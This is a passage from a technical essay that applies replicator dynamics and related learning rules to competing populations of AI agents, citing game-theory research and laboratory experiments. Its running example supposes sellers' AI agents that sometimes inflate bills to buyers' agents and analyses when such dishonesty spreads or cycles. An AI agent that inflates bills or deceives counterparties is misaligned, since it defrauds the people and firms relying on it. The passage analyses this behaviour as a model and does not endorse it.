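An attractor here is a minimal set of states that all nearby populations approach. It may be a single norm or a large region in which populations keep moving. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) shows that every attractor of the replicator equation contains a sink component and that component's content, which is all mixed states whose possible pairings belong to the component.

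They also show that if the whole graph is one component, the system can return to any state it starts from, given arbitrarily small, occasional disturbances. In the checking game, such disturbances could move the populations from one closed orbit to the next, and eventually to any orbit.

*The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (Biggar and Shames, 2023) proves that a zero-sum game has exactly one attractor, which is the content of the game's only sink component. This attractor depends only on the preference graph, so changing the payoffs doesn't affect it unless an arrow in the graph reverses.

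Biggar and Shames conjectured in 2022 that sink components and the long-run outcomes of the replicator equation always correspond one to one. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved the conjecture for attractors. It fails because the arrows show one side changing at a time, whereas the replicator equation lets both sides change together.

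In the terms game, when each side insists on its own terms, either side can gain by giving way, so arrows lead from this pair of strategies to the two norms. But the replicator equation also has a path from this pair along the dividing line to the mixed equilibrium, where all four pairs occur. In a larger game, the insisting pair and the two norms might belong to a sink component while the fourth pair did not. The path would then leave the component's content, even though no arrow leaves the component. Biggar and Papadimitriou call the pair where such a path begins a local source.

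In a game with three players, they show that a path of this kind can join two separate sink components. The players have three, three and two options, but the path runs through a part of the game in which each of them uses only two. Along the diagonal of that part, where all three choose their second option with the same probability w, the equation becomes

w′ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative, so paths lead from w = 0 up to w = 1/2, and from there to w = 1. No sequence of arrows connects the two ends, but any attractor that contains w = 0 must also contain w = 1. With two players, a longer chain of such paths has the same effect, so a game can have two sink components but only one attractor.

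Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition under which the graph is reliable for two players. It concerns every choice of two variants per side for which exactly three of the four possible pairs belong to the sink component. One of those three pairs is diagonally opposite the fourth. If the gains from leaving this opposite pair never exceed the gains from moving into it, the component's content is an attractor. The condition holds automatically when a component contains every combination of some set of variants, as all the components in the table above do, since each is either a single pair or the whole game.

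Even a correct attractor can be larger than the region where populations end up. Suppose that, in the original checking game, the sellers' developer also has agents that inflate bills clumsily. They earn 3 from buyers who trust and −1 from buyers who check, and buyers get the same payoffs as from other inflated bills. Clumsy inflating always earns 1 less than skilful inflating, so it dies out whenever both are present. But arrows lead from honesty to clumsy inflating when buyers trust, which makes all six pairs a single sink component. The graph correctly predicts cycling, but its sink component includes a variant that disappears from the cycle.

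## Whether rival developers' agents are separate populations

The first premise of the argument for cycling is that each developer's variants gain deployment share only from each other. This is plausible in the checking game, where a firm that needs a purchasing agent chooses among the buyers' variants because no seller's agent could do the job.

Many rival developers offer agents that do the same work for the same customers, so a user who gives up one developer's agent may switch to another's. If users do switch, all the variants belong to one population. How often this happens is a question for market data, discussed later.

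### One pool for both developers

Developer A's agents have a share s of the total use of A's and B's agents. Variant i has a share xᵢ of the use of A's agents, so its share of the total is s·xᵢ. Its payoff is fᵢ. The average payoffs of A's and B's agents are F and G, so the average across both developers' agents is M = sF + (1 − s)G.

The replicator equation for the pool makes s·xᵢ grow at the rate fᵢ − M. Summing over A's variants shows that s grows at the rate F − M, which gives

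s′ = s(1 − s)(F − G).

Since xᵢ is s·xᵢ divided by s, its growth rate is the difference between the two rates, (fᵢ − M) − (F − M). The pool's average cancels, and

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(fᵢ − F).

Each developer's variants therefore still follow their own replicator equation, even while users move between developers. The pooled dynamics reduce exactly to the two-population equation if the payoff differences among A's variants depend only on the mix of B's variants, and those among B's variants depend only on the mix of A's. The total share s then has no effect on either mix and only shows which developer is doing better.

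Suppose the buyers' and sellers' agents in the checking game compete for the same computing capacity, and every agent keeps meeting the other side's agents at the same rate. The closed orbits don't change, and because both sides earn 2 on average over a loop, s also returns to its starting value. A fee of 0.1 per deal on sellers would lower the payoffs of honesty and inflating equally, so the cycle still wouldn't change. But the log-odds of s would rise by 0.1 per time unit on average, taking the buyers' developer from half the capacity to 90 percent in about 22 time units. Payoffs that don't affect which variants win within each developer can therefore determine which developer survives.

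The condition fails if agents meet at random in the pool, because an agent from A then meets another of A's agents with probability s, A's share of the pool. If each developer's variants all do equally well against that developer's own agents, these meetings only slow the dynamics, multiplying the rates of change by 1 − s for A's variants and by s for B's. With a constant s, this is the two-population equation with unequal speeds. If some variants do better than others against their own developer's agents, the outcome can change completely.

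### The terms game in one pool

Suppose both developers offer trading agents that act for buyers in some deals and for sellers in others. Each variant either always insists on the terms that suit its client or always gives way, whichever side it is on. As in the terms game, when one agent insists and the other gives way, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both insist or both give way, neither earns anything.

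If h is the share of all agents that insist, insisting earns 2(1 − h) and giving way earns h. The replicator equation becomes

h′ = h(1 − h)(2 − 3h),

and h approaches 2/3 from any mixed start. With two populations, the same mixture is a saddle, but in one pool it attracts.

The developers can end up with different mixes of agents. Suppose they start with equal shares of the pool, and 80 percent of A's agents insist but only 20 percent of B's do. Insisting initially has the higher payoff, so A gains users until two thirds of all agents insist. By then A has 60 percent of the pool, and about 89 percent of its agents insist, compared with a third of B's. Neither developer then has an advantage, so the difference left by their starting mixes persists.

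The choice between one and two populations already affects research on AI agents. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) models agents that schedule household appliances. If two agents run at the preferred time, they cause congestion and each loses 1. If one moves to another time, it loses 1 plus a penalty for inconvenience, and the other loses nothing. They can take turns over repeated encounters if one starts at the preferred time, the other starts at another time, and each then copies the other's last choice.

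Perera and colleagues use the two-population equation because turn-taking requires the two players to open with different moves, and they state that agents never play within their own population. But households have no fixed sides in this game. With an inconvenience cost of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95 per round, their payoff table implies that a single population would settle with about 12 percent of agents starting away from the preferred time. Only about a fifth of pairs would take turns, and the average cost per round would be 0.97, compared with 0.75 if two populations reached the turn-taking norm.

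### Agents that adapt to their role

Norms can still form when all agents are in one pool. In the trading example, agents treated both roles alike. If they can recognise their role, two more variants are possible, one that always proposes P and one that always proposes Q. At the mixed state, these earn the same as the existing agents. But a small group that always proposes P makes P more attractive to both buyers and sellers, so the group gains share, slowly at first. With all four variants present, almost every starting mix leads to one of the two norms.

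Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, analyse such pools for any game with two roles and two options in each. One of their examples is a territorial conflict between spiders, where each is sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder. If losing an escalated fight is harmful enough, there are two stable conventions: owners escalate and intruders flee, or the reverse.

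Opposed interests give a stranger result. Let the agents in the checking game act for buyers and sellers in turn, so that each variant combines a way of buying with a way of selling. The ratio

K = (share trusting and honest × share checking and inflating) / (share trusting and inflating × share checking and honest)

measures whether trusting buyers tend to be honest sellers. It equals 1 when the two traits are independent and exceeds 1 when trust goes with honesty. K stays constant along every path, because the payoff gap between trusting and checking is the same for honest agents as for inflating ones.

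With x for the trusting share of all agents, y for the honest share, and D for the share that is both trusting and honest minus xy, the shares follow

x′ = x(1 − x)(3y − 2) + D(2 − 4x)

y′ = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x) + D(3y − 2),

if each agent makes one purchase and one sale per time unit. When K is 1, D is 0 and the two-population equation returns, with its closed orbits. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that this happens only on that one surface of states. Elsewhere, the paths spiral.

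The extra terms arise because selection on one trait also changes the share of the other. If D is positive, honest agents are disproportionately trusting. When more than half the agents trust, honesty loses share, which also lowers trust back towards one half. When more than two thirds are honest, trust gains share, which raises honesty still further. The stabilising effect on trust has a strength of 4D and the destabilising effect on honesty a strength of 3D, so the populations spiral inwards. If D is negative, both effects change sign and the populations spiral outwards.

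For example, let the pool be near its equilibrium, with these shares of all agents:

| | Trust goes with honesty | Trust goes with inflating |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting and honest** | 43% | 23% |
| **Trusting and inflating** | 7% | 27% |
| **Checking and honest** | 23% | 43% |
| **Checking and inflating** | 27% | 7% |
| **K** | 7.4 | 0.13 |
| **Small swings, per loop** | Shrink by about 35% | Grow by about 53% |

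In both columns, half the agents trust and two thirds are honest, so an observer who measured only those two figures could not tell how the pool would evolve.

Gaunersdorfer and colleagues prove that there are no closed orbits when K differs from 1, unless the two effects are exactly equal in size. Paths that spiral outwards approach a heteroclinic cycle through four near-uniform states. Even inward spirals offer little security, because each value of K has its own rest point and nothing restores K after a disturbance. Random fluctuations can carry the pool along this line of rest points into the half where paths spiral outwards. There, some variants become so rare that chance eliminates them, eventually leaving a single variant that nobody could have predicted. This survivor isn't a norm, because another variant would invade if someone reintroduced it.

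In biology, sexual reproduction can break the link between the two traits by recombining genes. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues add recombination to the equation and show that K then approaches 1 from every starting mix that includes all four variants. A developer could do something similar by building new agents from one agent's buying module and another's selling module. If this happened often enough, the pool would behave like two separate populations even though every agent played both roles.

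### When variants also meet their own developer's agents

In an intermediate case, users don't move between developers, but agents interact with both their own developer's agents and the rival's. Let κ be the weight of interactions with the rival's agents and 1 − κ the weight of interactions within the developer's own population. The two-population equation assumes that κ is 1.

In the version of the terms game where agents insist or give way, let x and y be the insisting shares of A's and B's agents. Then

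x′ = x(1 − x)[2 − 3((1 − κ)x + κy)],

and y′ has the same form with x and y exchanged. If both shares are slightly above 2/3, they fall back at a rate of 2/3, whatever κ is. If one is above and the other equally far below, the gap changes at a rate of (2/3)(2κ − 1). It closes when agents mostly meet colleagues and widens when they mostly meet rivals.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, worked out the outcomes for games of this type. With the payoffs here, they are:

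| Weight on rivals, κ | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Two thirds of each developer's agents insist |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | All of one developer's agents insist, and the other's remain mixed |
| Above 2/3 | All of one developer's agents insist, and all of the other's give way |

The middle outcome occurs only when the two populations are partly separate. At κ = 0.6, for example, one sixth of the more accommodating developer's agents still insist.

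A norm can thus survive even if nearly a third of encounters are between colleagues. When agents meet at random in a pool, the gap neither closes nor widens, which is why the developers in the earlier example could remain different without drifting further apart. They would converge if their agents had a slight preference for dealing with colleagues, and specialise if the preference were for rivals.

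The analysis so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way towards its own developer's agents as towards a rival's. Benndorf and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when players can't tell the groups apart, or when adapting to each group would take too much effort. Agents that recognise others from their own developer could follow a fixed protocol among themselves. All variants would then do equally well in those meetings, and the two-population equation would apply again, slowed by a factor of κ.

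### A stability condition for two populations

Ross Cressman and co-authors developed a general test for mixed states when agents meet both colleagues and rivals. Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024), in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, give three versions of it. In one version, a state passes if, at every other state close to it, at least one population would earn more by using its equilibrium mix than its current mix. For a state with all variants present, it is equivalent to find a positive number r such that

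(A's gain from returning) + r × (B's gain from returning) > 0

at every other state. A mixed state that passes attracts and holds nearby populations under the replicator equation.

In the terms game, let ξ and η be the deviations of the two insisting shares from 2/3. With r = 1, the sum is

3[(1 − κ)(ξ² + η²) + 2κξη].

The hardest case is η = −ξ, where the sum is 6ξ²(1 − 2κ). The mixed state therefore passes exactly when κ is below 1/2, the same limit as before.

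Without meetings between colleagues, the checking game narrowly fails the condition that at least one side gains by returning after any deviation. Let ξ now be the deviation of trust from 1/2, and η that of honesty from 2/3. The buyers' gain from returning is −3ξη and the sellers' is 4ξη. One of these is positive if both sides have deviated, but both are zero if only the buyers have, because η is then zero.

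Effects within each population can close this gap. The congested inspection service from the earlier example adds k(1/2 − x) to the advantage of trusting over checking, which adds kξ² to the buyers' gain from returning. If a similar effect adds mη² to the sellers' gain, choosing r = 3/4 makes the sum kξ² + ¾mη². This is positive for every deviation if k and m are both positive, however small.

Passing the test is sufficient for a state to be attracting, but not necessary. If only the buyers have such an effect, the state fails the test when only the level of honesty deviates, yet it is still attracting. With k = 0.5, small swings shrink by about 38 percent per loop. Swings can also grow if checking agents share the cost of inspections, because checking then becomes cheaper as more agents do it, which makes k negative.

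With more than two developers, the test becomes less informative. *Evolutionary Stability Concepts for N-Species Frequency-Dependent Interactions* (Cressman, Garay and Hofbauer, 2001) shows that extending the test directly guarantees stability only if all members of a species behave alike. If a species contains different variants, their shares are not guaranteed to settle. The paper introduces a stronger condition that covers both cases.

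### Experiments with coupled groups

Researchers have tested these predictions on people with the hawk–dove game, a model of conflict over a resource. Two hawks earn 0 points each, and two doves earn 9 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 15 and the dove 3. Playing hawk therefore earns 6 points more than playing dove against a dove, and 3 points less against a hawk. These differences are three times those between insisting and giving way in the terms game, so the predictions are the same.

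Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, compared the two extremes. They ran eight sessions of 20 two-minute periods, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Players could switch strategies at any time and earned points continuously. In half of the periods they played against everyone else, and in the other half only against members of the other group. Nobody told them which rule applied.

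In one pool, an estimated 69 percent played hawk at the end of a period, close to the predicted 67 percent. With two groups, the estimate was 58 percent, compared with a prediction of 50. The two groups' hawk shares differed by 60 percentage points. In one pool the difference was 23 points, about what chance alone would produce in such small groups. The same people, with the same payoffs, moved towards a mixture or towards specialisation depending on whom they played against.

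Benndorf and colleagues tested the range between these extremes. In each of six sessions, 24 people formed two groups of 12 and played six 210-second parts, one for each value of κ. The order of the values varied between sessions, and players changed groups at random before each part. Two payoff tables on the screen showed players what they earned from their own group and from the other one. The researchers used the last 60 seconds of each part as the outcome.

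| Weight on the other group, κ | Predicted gap in hawk shares | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions; 0.45 in the other |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The gap was larger at κ = 0.6 than at κ = 0.4 in every session, and larger again at κ = 0.8. The change therefore occurs roughly where the theory predicts, but more gradually, and the point at which groups separate varies. Slow convergence may explain part of this. At κ = 0.6, the weakest force pulling the groups towards the predicted state is only a sixth as strong as at κ = 1. *Games With Coupled Populations* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2021), a follow-up with 48 different games, supports this explanation, because play ended further from the prediction where the attraction was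 weaker.

Another part of the discrepancy comes from motives the model leaves out. When κ was 1, nearly everyone in the more aggressive group played hawk, but in several sessions so did almost 20 percent of the other group, even though they would have earned more by playing dove. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that these players were trying to push both groups towards the equilibrium that favoured their own side. The replicator equation does not include such sacrifices, but a developer with enough money could make them by keeping an unprofitable variant in use.

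Testing whether contact between colleagues makes cycles shrink or grow would require a game like the checking game. The hawk–dove game cannot test this because, in any symmetric game with two options, each side's choice changes the other's incentives in the same direction, so their interests are never opposed.

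## How noise, mutation and update rules change the prediction

The checking game has closed orbits only because the quantity

H = 2 ln x + 2 ln(1 − x) + 2 ln y + ln(1 − y)

stays exactly constant, where x is the trusting share of buyers' agents and y the honest share of sellers' agents. H is highest at the mixed equilibrium. If a small correction to the replicator equation makes H rise, the swings shrink and the populations approach that equilibrium. If it makes H fall, the swings widen.

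Suppose a correction adds p to the rate at which the log-odds of trust change, and q to the rate for honesty. Then

H′ = (2 − 4x)p + (2 − 3y)q.

An extra advantage for trusting agents pushes the population mix inward when fewer than half of the buyers' agents trust, and outward when more than half do. For honest agents, the threshold is two thirds.

A similar formula holds for a single population playing zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) shows that if each type i, with population share xᵢ, receives an extra payoff sᵢ, the logarithm of the product of the three shares changes at the rate Σ(1 − 3xᵢ)sᵢ. A penalty that falls only on types with less than a third of the population therefore lowers this product and drives the orbits towards the edges.

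### Simultaneous and alternating steps

The replicator equation assumes that shares adjust continuously. Both sides could instead measure payoffs at the same moment, adjust, and then wait before measuring again. In the standard version, multiplicative weights, each side updates its log-odds by adding the step size times the current payoff difference.

Such steps always lower H. H is concave in the log-odds, so each of its contours encloses a convex region. The populations move in a straight line along the tangent to their contour, so each step ends outside that region, where H is lower.

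The table starts at 60 percent trust and 50 percent honesty and uses steps of 0.5 time units, so sixteen steps cover about one cycle. In the last column, the two sides take turns, with buyers' agents adjusting first and sellers' agents then responding to the new mix of buyers.

| Steps | Simultaneous: trust, honesty | Simultaneous: H | Alternating: trust, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 50% | −4.93 | 60%, 50% |
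| 4 | 30%, 52% | −5.17 | 36%, 61% |
| 8 | 30%, 88% | −5.48 | 42%, 81% |
| 12 | 65%, 93% | −5.78 | 63%, 74% |
| 16 | 86%, 63% | −6.18 | 59%, 49% |

Trust never exceeds 67 percent on the exact orbit, but with simultaneous steps it reaches 86 percent within one cycle. Small swings grow to about 3.5 times their size per cycle at this step size, but by only about 14 percent per cycle with steps of 0.05.

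Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that simultaneous updates move away from an interior equilibrium. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) shows that the updates also expand volume and are chaotic, meaning that small differences between starting points grow. This remains true if the two sides use different step sizes or slowly reduce them. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, add that play repeatedly gets stuck near pairs of pure strategies, even if the only equilibrium is fully mixed. In coordination games, simultaneous updates contract volume instead.

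Random sampling makes a return to the middle even less likely. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) considers players who update after randomly drawn play, in games whose fully mixed equilibrium has rational probabilities. Once the players leave a region in the interior, their expected return time is infinite.

Alternating steps behave much more like the continuous equation. Hofbauer proposed them as its natural counterpart in discrete time and showed that they preserve volume. In his simulations of Dawkins's battle of the sexes, the states seemed to lie on smooth closed curves. In the last column of the table, H fluctuates but doesn't drift.

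Recurrence also requires the paths to stay bounded. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves both properties for a related method in zero-sum games where the players' choices have no limits. For alternating multiplicative weights, *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) only conjectures that a slightly modified version of H stays bounded when the steps are small. *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent* (Katona, Wang and Wibisono, 2024) uses such a modified quantity to show that after K steps, the average play is within order K^(−4/5) of equilibrium, measured by how much either player could still gain by changing strategy.

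### Random shocks to payoffs

Payoffs also vary for reasons unrelated to the mix of variants, such as a busy week or an outage. Suppose that independent shocks with standard deviation σ per time unit affect each variant's accumulated payoff. The shocks move the log-odds equally often in each direction, but because H is concave, a move one way lowers it by more than the opposite move raises it. On average H changes at the rate

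−σ²[4x(1 − x) + 3y(1 − y)].

With σ = 0.1, H falls by about 0.12 per lap on the example orbit, which is half the difference in H between that orbit and the peak.

*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* proves how such shocks affect a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. Under technical conditions that the replicator equation meets, its main theorems state that:

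- In every game, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time.
- A set of all mixtures of certain pure strategies attracts and holds nearby states exactly when no reply that does at least as well leads out of it.
- A single state attracts and holds nearby states, with probability as close to one as desired, exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria.
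- In a harmonic game, the average distance from the mixed equilibrium, as measured by the counterpart of H, grows without limit.
- In a harmonic game, the expected time to leave any region away from the edges is finite, but the expected time to return from near the edges is infinite.
- In a harmonic game, no smaller set of pure strategies attracts.

The checking game is harmonic, so shocks push its populations towards the edges, but the populations don't settle at any one pair of variants. The norms in the terms game survive these shocks, as does the norm of trust and honesty when the marketplace fines inflated bills heavily.

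Populations can keep returning near their starting shares even when the expected return time is infinite. If all variants earned the same and only shocks moved the shares, the log-odds of two populations with two variants each would follow a random walk in the plane. Such a walk keeps coming back near its start, although the average wait is infinite. With three populations, the walk would be three-dimensional and would eventually stop returning.

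The results also depend on where the noise enters. In biological models, shocks often affect the reproduction of everyone who uses a variant. A variant's long-run growth rate is then its average growth rate minus half the variance, so if payoffs are equal, the variant with the most variable growth dies out. In the checking game, inflated bills earn 2 more than honest ones from trusting buyers, but inflating could still fail to spread among those buyers if the variance of its growth exceeded that of honesty by more than 4. Populations close to full trust and honesty would then move toward that state, because adjusting the game for variance would make it a strict equilibrium, which the original game lacks.

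A third model adds noise to copying between pairs of agents. If the noise is strong enough, every pair of pure strategies attracts nearby play, whatever the payoffs. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) finds that with this kind of noise, play in zero-sum games converges to the edges of the strategy space at any noise level.

*Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (Kroumi, 2026) notes that noise in one-population models can stabilise or destabilise a mixed equilibrium, depending on the game and the dynamics. In one of its examples, all strategies are equally good on average, but payoff fluctuations allow a particular mixed strategy to drive out any single rival.

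### Mutation and the return of lost variants

Suppose that, besides copying others, each agent switches at random to the other variant on its side at a rate μ. This adds μ(1 − 2x) to x′ and μ(1 − 2y) to y′. Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey models a steady inflow of all types in one population, which gives the same term when there are two types.

The extra term matters most when a variant is rare. In the checking game, it shrinks areas everywhere in log-odds coordinates, so closed orbits are impossible and every path approaches a single mixed state. With μ = 0.02, about 49 percent of buyers' agents trust and about 67 percent of sellers' agents are honest at that state. Small swings around it shrink by about 29 percent per loop.

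Mutation also limits how long the population stays near each state in a heteroclinic cycle. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, where a loss lowers payoff more than a win raises it, each stay was about 1.8 times as long as the one before. A mutation rate of one in ten thousand per time unit keeps the losing type's share from falling much below 0.0001. When that type starts to grow at its rate of 0.55, it takes over in about ln(10,000)/0.55, or 17, time units, so the stays stop lengthening at roughly that duration.

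Hofbauer expects mutation to stabilise mixed equilibria in larger games too, if small deviations would neither grow nor shrink in the linear approximation without mutation. But he warns that only populations that start close to the equilibrium may converge to it, because the terms left out of the linear approximation, which make such equilibria unstable without mutation, matter more farther from the equilibrium.

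### Dividing by the average payoff

The biologist John Maynard Smith used a version of the two-population equation that divides each side's rate of change by that side's average payoff:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] / (x·Ay),

and similarly for y. Payoffs must be positive, if necessary after adding a constant to all of them. The equation has the same equilibria as before, but a side now adjusts faster when it is doing badly.

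With P for the buyers' average payoff and Q for the sellers', areas in log-odds change at the rate

−x(1 − x)(3y − 2)²/P² − y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)²/Q².

This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. As buyers' agents move to the better reply, their average payoff rises. The update rule divides by that average, so they slow down and overshoot less. Multiplying by it instead would reverse the sign and widen the swings.

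The effect weakens as the swings get smaller. Without an added constant, swings as wide as those in the example shrink by roughly a tenth in the first lap, and swings half as wide shrink by only about a quarter as much.

Hofbauer reports that under Maynard Smith's version, the equilibrium of every constant-sum game attracts all populations that start with every variant present. This result doesn't extend to all games. With three variants on each side, some equilibria that look neutral in the linear approximation remain unstable, at least if the added constant is large.

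### Copying after looking at several others

Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in cyclic games with two variants on each side, the mixed equilibrium becomes stable if agents observe two or more others, instead of one, before deciding whether to switch. Observing just one more agent can therefore turn endless cycling into convergence. As the number observed grows without limit, the dynamics approach Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamics.

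If agents also update in simultaneous steps, the two corrections push in opposite directions. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the populations may then approach a closed curve around an unstable equilibrium. This is possible because the outward push from the steps is proportional to the size of the swings, while the inward push grows with the cube of that size. Small swings therefore grow and large ones shrink.

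In Maynard Smith's version with steps of 0.05, they balance once trust is swinging between an estimated 36 and 64 percent, whatever the size of the initial swing.

### Anticipating the other side

Suppose that each side responds to the mix it expects a short time τ from now, based on the current trend. To first order in τ, H then changes at the rate

3τy(1 − y)(2 − 4x)² + 4τx(1 − x)(3y − 2)².

This is positive except at the equilibrium. With τ = 0.1, small swings shrink by about 40 percent per loop. When trust is rising, sellers' agents that look ahead start inflating bills sooner, which ends the rise earlier.

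Old information instead makes small swings grow, by about 67 percent per loop if each side responds to the mix from 0.1 time units ago. Simultaneous steps also make swings grow, because between updates each side acts on information that is on average half a step old.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, studied "optimistic" multiplicative weights, an update rule that builds a forecast of this kind into each step. They proved that play itself converges in zero-sum games, not just its average over time. Cheung and Piliouras found that this rule contracts volume in zero-sum games but expands it in coordination games, so looking ahead does not stabilise play in general.

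### Smoothed best replies

Agents might also choose directly between the available variants without copying anyone. Under the logit rule, they usually choose the variant with the higher payoff, but they sometimes choose the other, more often when the difference is small. For buyers' agents the rule gives

x′ = 1/(1 + e^(−(3y − 2)/ε)) − x,

where ε measures how imprecisely they choose. The equation for sellers' agents has the same form, with 2 − 4x as the payoff difference.

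The term −x makes agents' old choices fade at a constant rate. In the checking game, every path therefore approaches a single mixed state. With ε = 0.5, about 44 percent of buyers' agents trust and 62 percent of sellers' agents are honest in this state. Small swings around it almost disappear within one cycle. As ε approaches zero, the mixed state approaches the Nash equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sigmund report in their survey that smoothed best replies converge in zero-sum games generally. Exact best replies also converge in these games if a constant fraction of agents revise their choice at any time. Unlike copying, both rules can bring back a variant that nobody uses any more.

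### Scoring by logarithms

Cycling persists under one change in how agents evaluate their options. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, treat the replicator equation as a model of how an agent reasons when it plans against an opponent. They replace the expected payoff (Ay)ᵢ with a sum of payoffs weighted by the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities. Each option then counts as a hypothesis about what the opponent will do, and the agent updates its belief in that hypothesis by Bayes's rule.

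Cyclic games with two options per side keep their closed orbits, because how fast each side's log-odds change still depends only on the other side. The rest point moves, however. In the checking game, the advantage of trust becomes ln y − 2 ln(1 − y), which is zero when y, the share of sellers' agents that are honest, is about 38 percent instead of 67 percent. In matching pennies, a simple cyclic game, all orbits now take the same time, whereas under expected payoffs wider orbits take longer.

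The rule has a more drastic effect in games where one option is always better. It reverses the direction of change, so the better option dies out. Players end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting in a game where cooperation is always better.

### Payoffs that change with the population

The payoffs themselves may change with the mix of variants. For example, a marketplace might change its fees as dishonest bills become more common. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* treats such an environment as another population with its own replicator equation. In one of its models, n types play a version of rock-paper-scissors while n environmental variables alter their payoffs. Each variable grows when its type is rare, which raises that type's payoff.

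If the combined game is a rescaled zero-sum game and has an interior equilibrium, the motion is still recurrent. The recurring state includes the environment, so the payoffs recur too. Payoffs that change over time therefore don't necessarily make the swings grow or shrink.

In a simulation with 64 players, the state returned roughly to its starting point within several hundred steps, but a closer return took more than 100,000.

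These results don't cover payoffs that change for outside reasons. If the cost of checking a bill fell from 1 to 0.5, the equilibrium share of sellers' agents that are honest would rise from 67 to 83 percent, and the populations would cycle around this new equilibrium. If the cost kept falling, the equilibrium would keep moving, so the shares would not return to their old values even though the two sides still had opposed interests.

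### Finite populations

Chance matters more when there are few agents. Suppose each side has N agents, and each agent copies a randomly chosen agent on its own side at a rate of 4 minus its own payoff. This is one of the copying rules that lead to the replicator equation in very large populations. Agents with equal payoffs still copy each other, so the shares fluctuate even at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, H falls on average by about 14/N per time unit. At that rate, H would fall from its peak to its value on the example's orbit within two time units with 100 agents on each side, and in about 180 time units with 10,000.

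Eventually one variant dies out. Copying can't bring it back, and the rest of the outcome usually follows from the payoffs:

| First variant lost | Variant that then spreads | Final pair |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating | Trusting | Trust, honest |
| Checking | Inflating | Trust, inflate |
| Honest | Checking | Check, inflate |
| Trusting | Honest | Check, honest |

A small market could become entirely trusting and honest because the last agent that inflated bills happened to copy an honest one. This would look like a norm, but if a single new agent inflated bills, others would probably copy it.

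### How the departures compare

| Departure from the basic equation | Effect on swings in games like the checking game | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | Widen | Bailey and Piliouras |
| Shocks to accumulated payoffs | Widen on average | *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* |
| Few agents | Widen on average until a variant is lost | Calculation from a copying rule in Hofbauer and Sigmund |
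| Alternating steps | No steady change | Hofbauer |
| Logarithmic scoring | No steady change, but a different centre | Ruiz-Serra and colleagues |
| Payoffs that evolve with the shares | No steady change if the combined game is rescaled zero-sum | *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* |
| Mutation or steady re-entry | Shrink | Hofbauer |
| Division by average payoff | Shrink | Hofbauer |
| Observing two or more others | Shrink | Hofbauer and Sigmund |
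| Anticipation | Shrink | Daskalakis and Panageas |
| Smoothed best replies | Shrink | Hofbauer and Sigmund |

In a real market several of these corrections would act at once, and the basic equation doesn't show which is strongest. For small swings in the checking game, simultaneous steps of length h widen the swings at a rate of about h/3, while mutation at rate μ shrinks them at about 2.25μ. With steps of 0.05, a mutation rate of 0.8 percent per time unit is enough to turn growing swings into a steady mixture. Because such small terms determine whether the swings die out or keep growing, opposed interests alone are not enough to predict lasting cycles.

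Noise, mutation and different update rules do not create a norm in the checking game as long as its payoffs stay the same. Chance or strong noise can hold the populations in a state where each uses only one strategy, but in all four such states one side would earn more by switching.

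## What moves deployment shares in the market for AI models

The third premise of the argument for cycling is that a variant's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over its population's average. In practice, customers decide how much each variant is used, and they may care about things other than how well it does against a rival's agents. Sales data show what customers respond to, although most of the data are about the models that agents run on.

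### From customers' choices to the replicator equation

Let vᵢ be the appeal of version i, a number that combines everything customers like or dislike about it. Their needs differ, so they don't all choose the version with the highest appeal. Under logit choice, the rule behind the smoothed best replies discussed earlier, version i gets the share

sᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vₖ).

If two versions have appeals of 2 and 1, their shares are 73 and 27 percent. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

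sᵢ′ = sᵢ(vᵢ′ − Σ sₖvₖ′).

This has the form of the replicator equation, but the rate at which a version's appeal changes takes the place of its payoff. A version that is better than its competitors by a constant margin keeps a larger share but doesn't gain any more, so the shares in the example stay at 73 and 27 percent. In the replicator equation, a constant payoff advantage would keep raising the better version's share.

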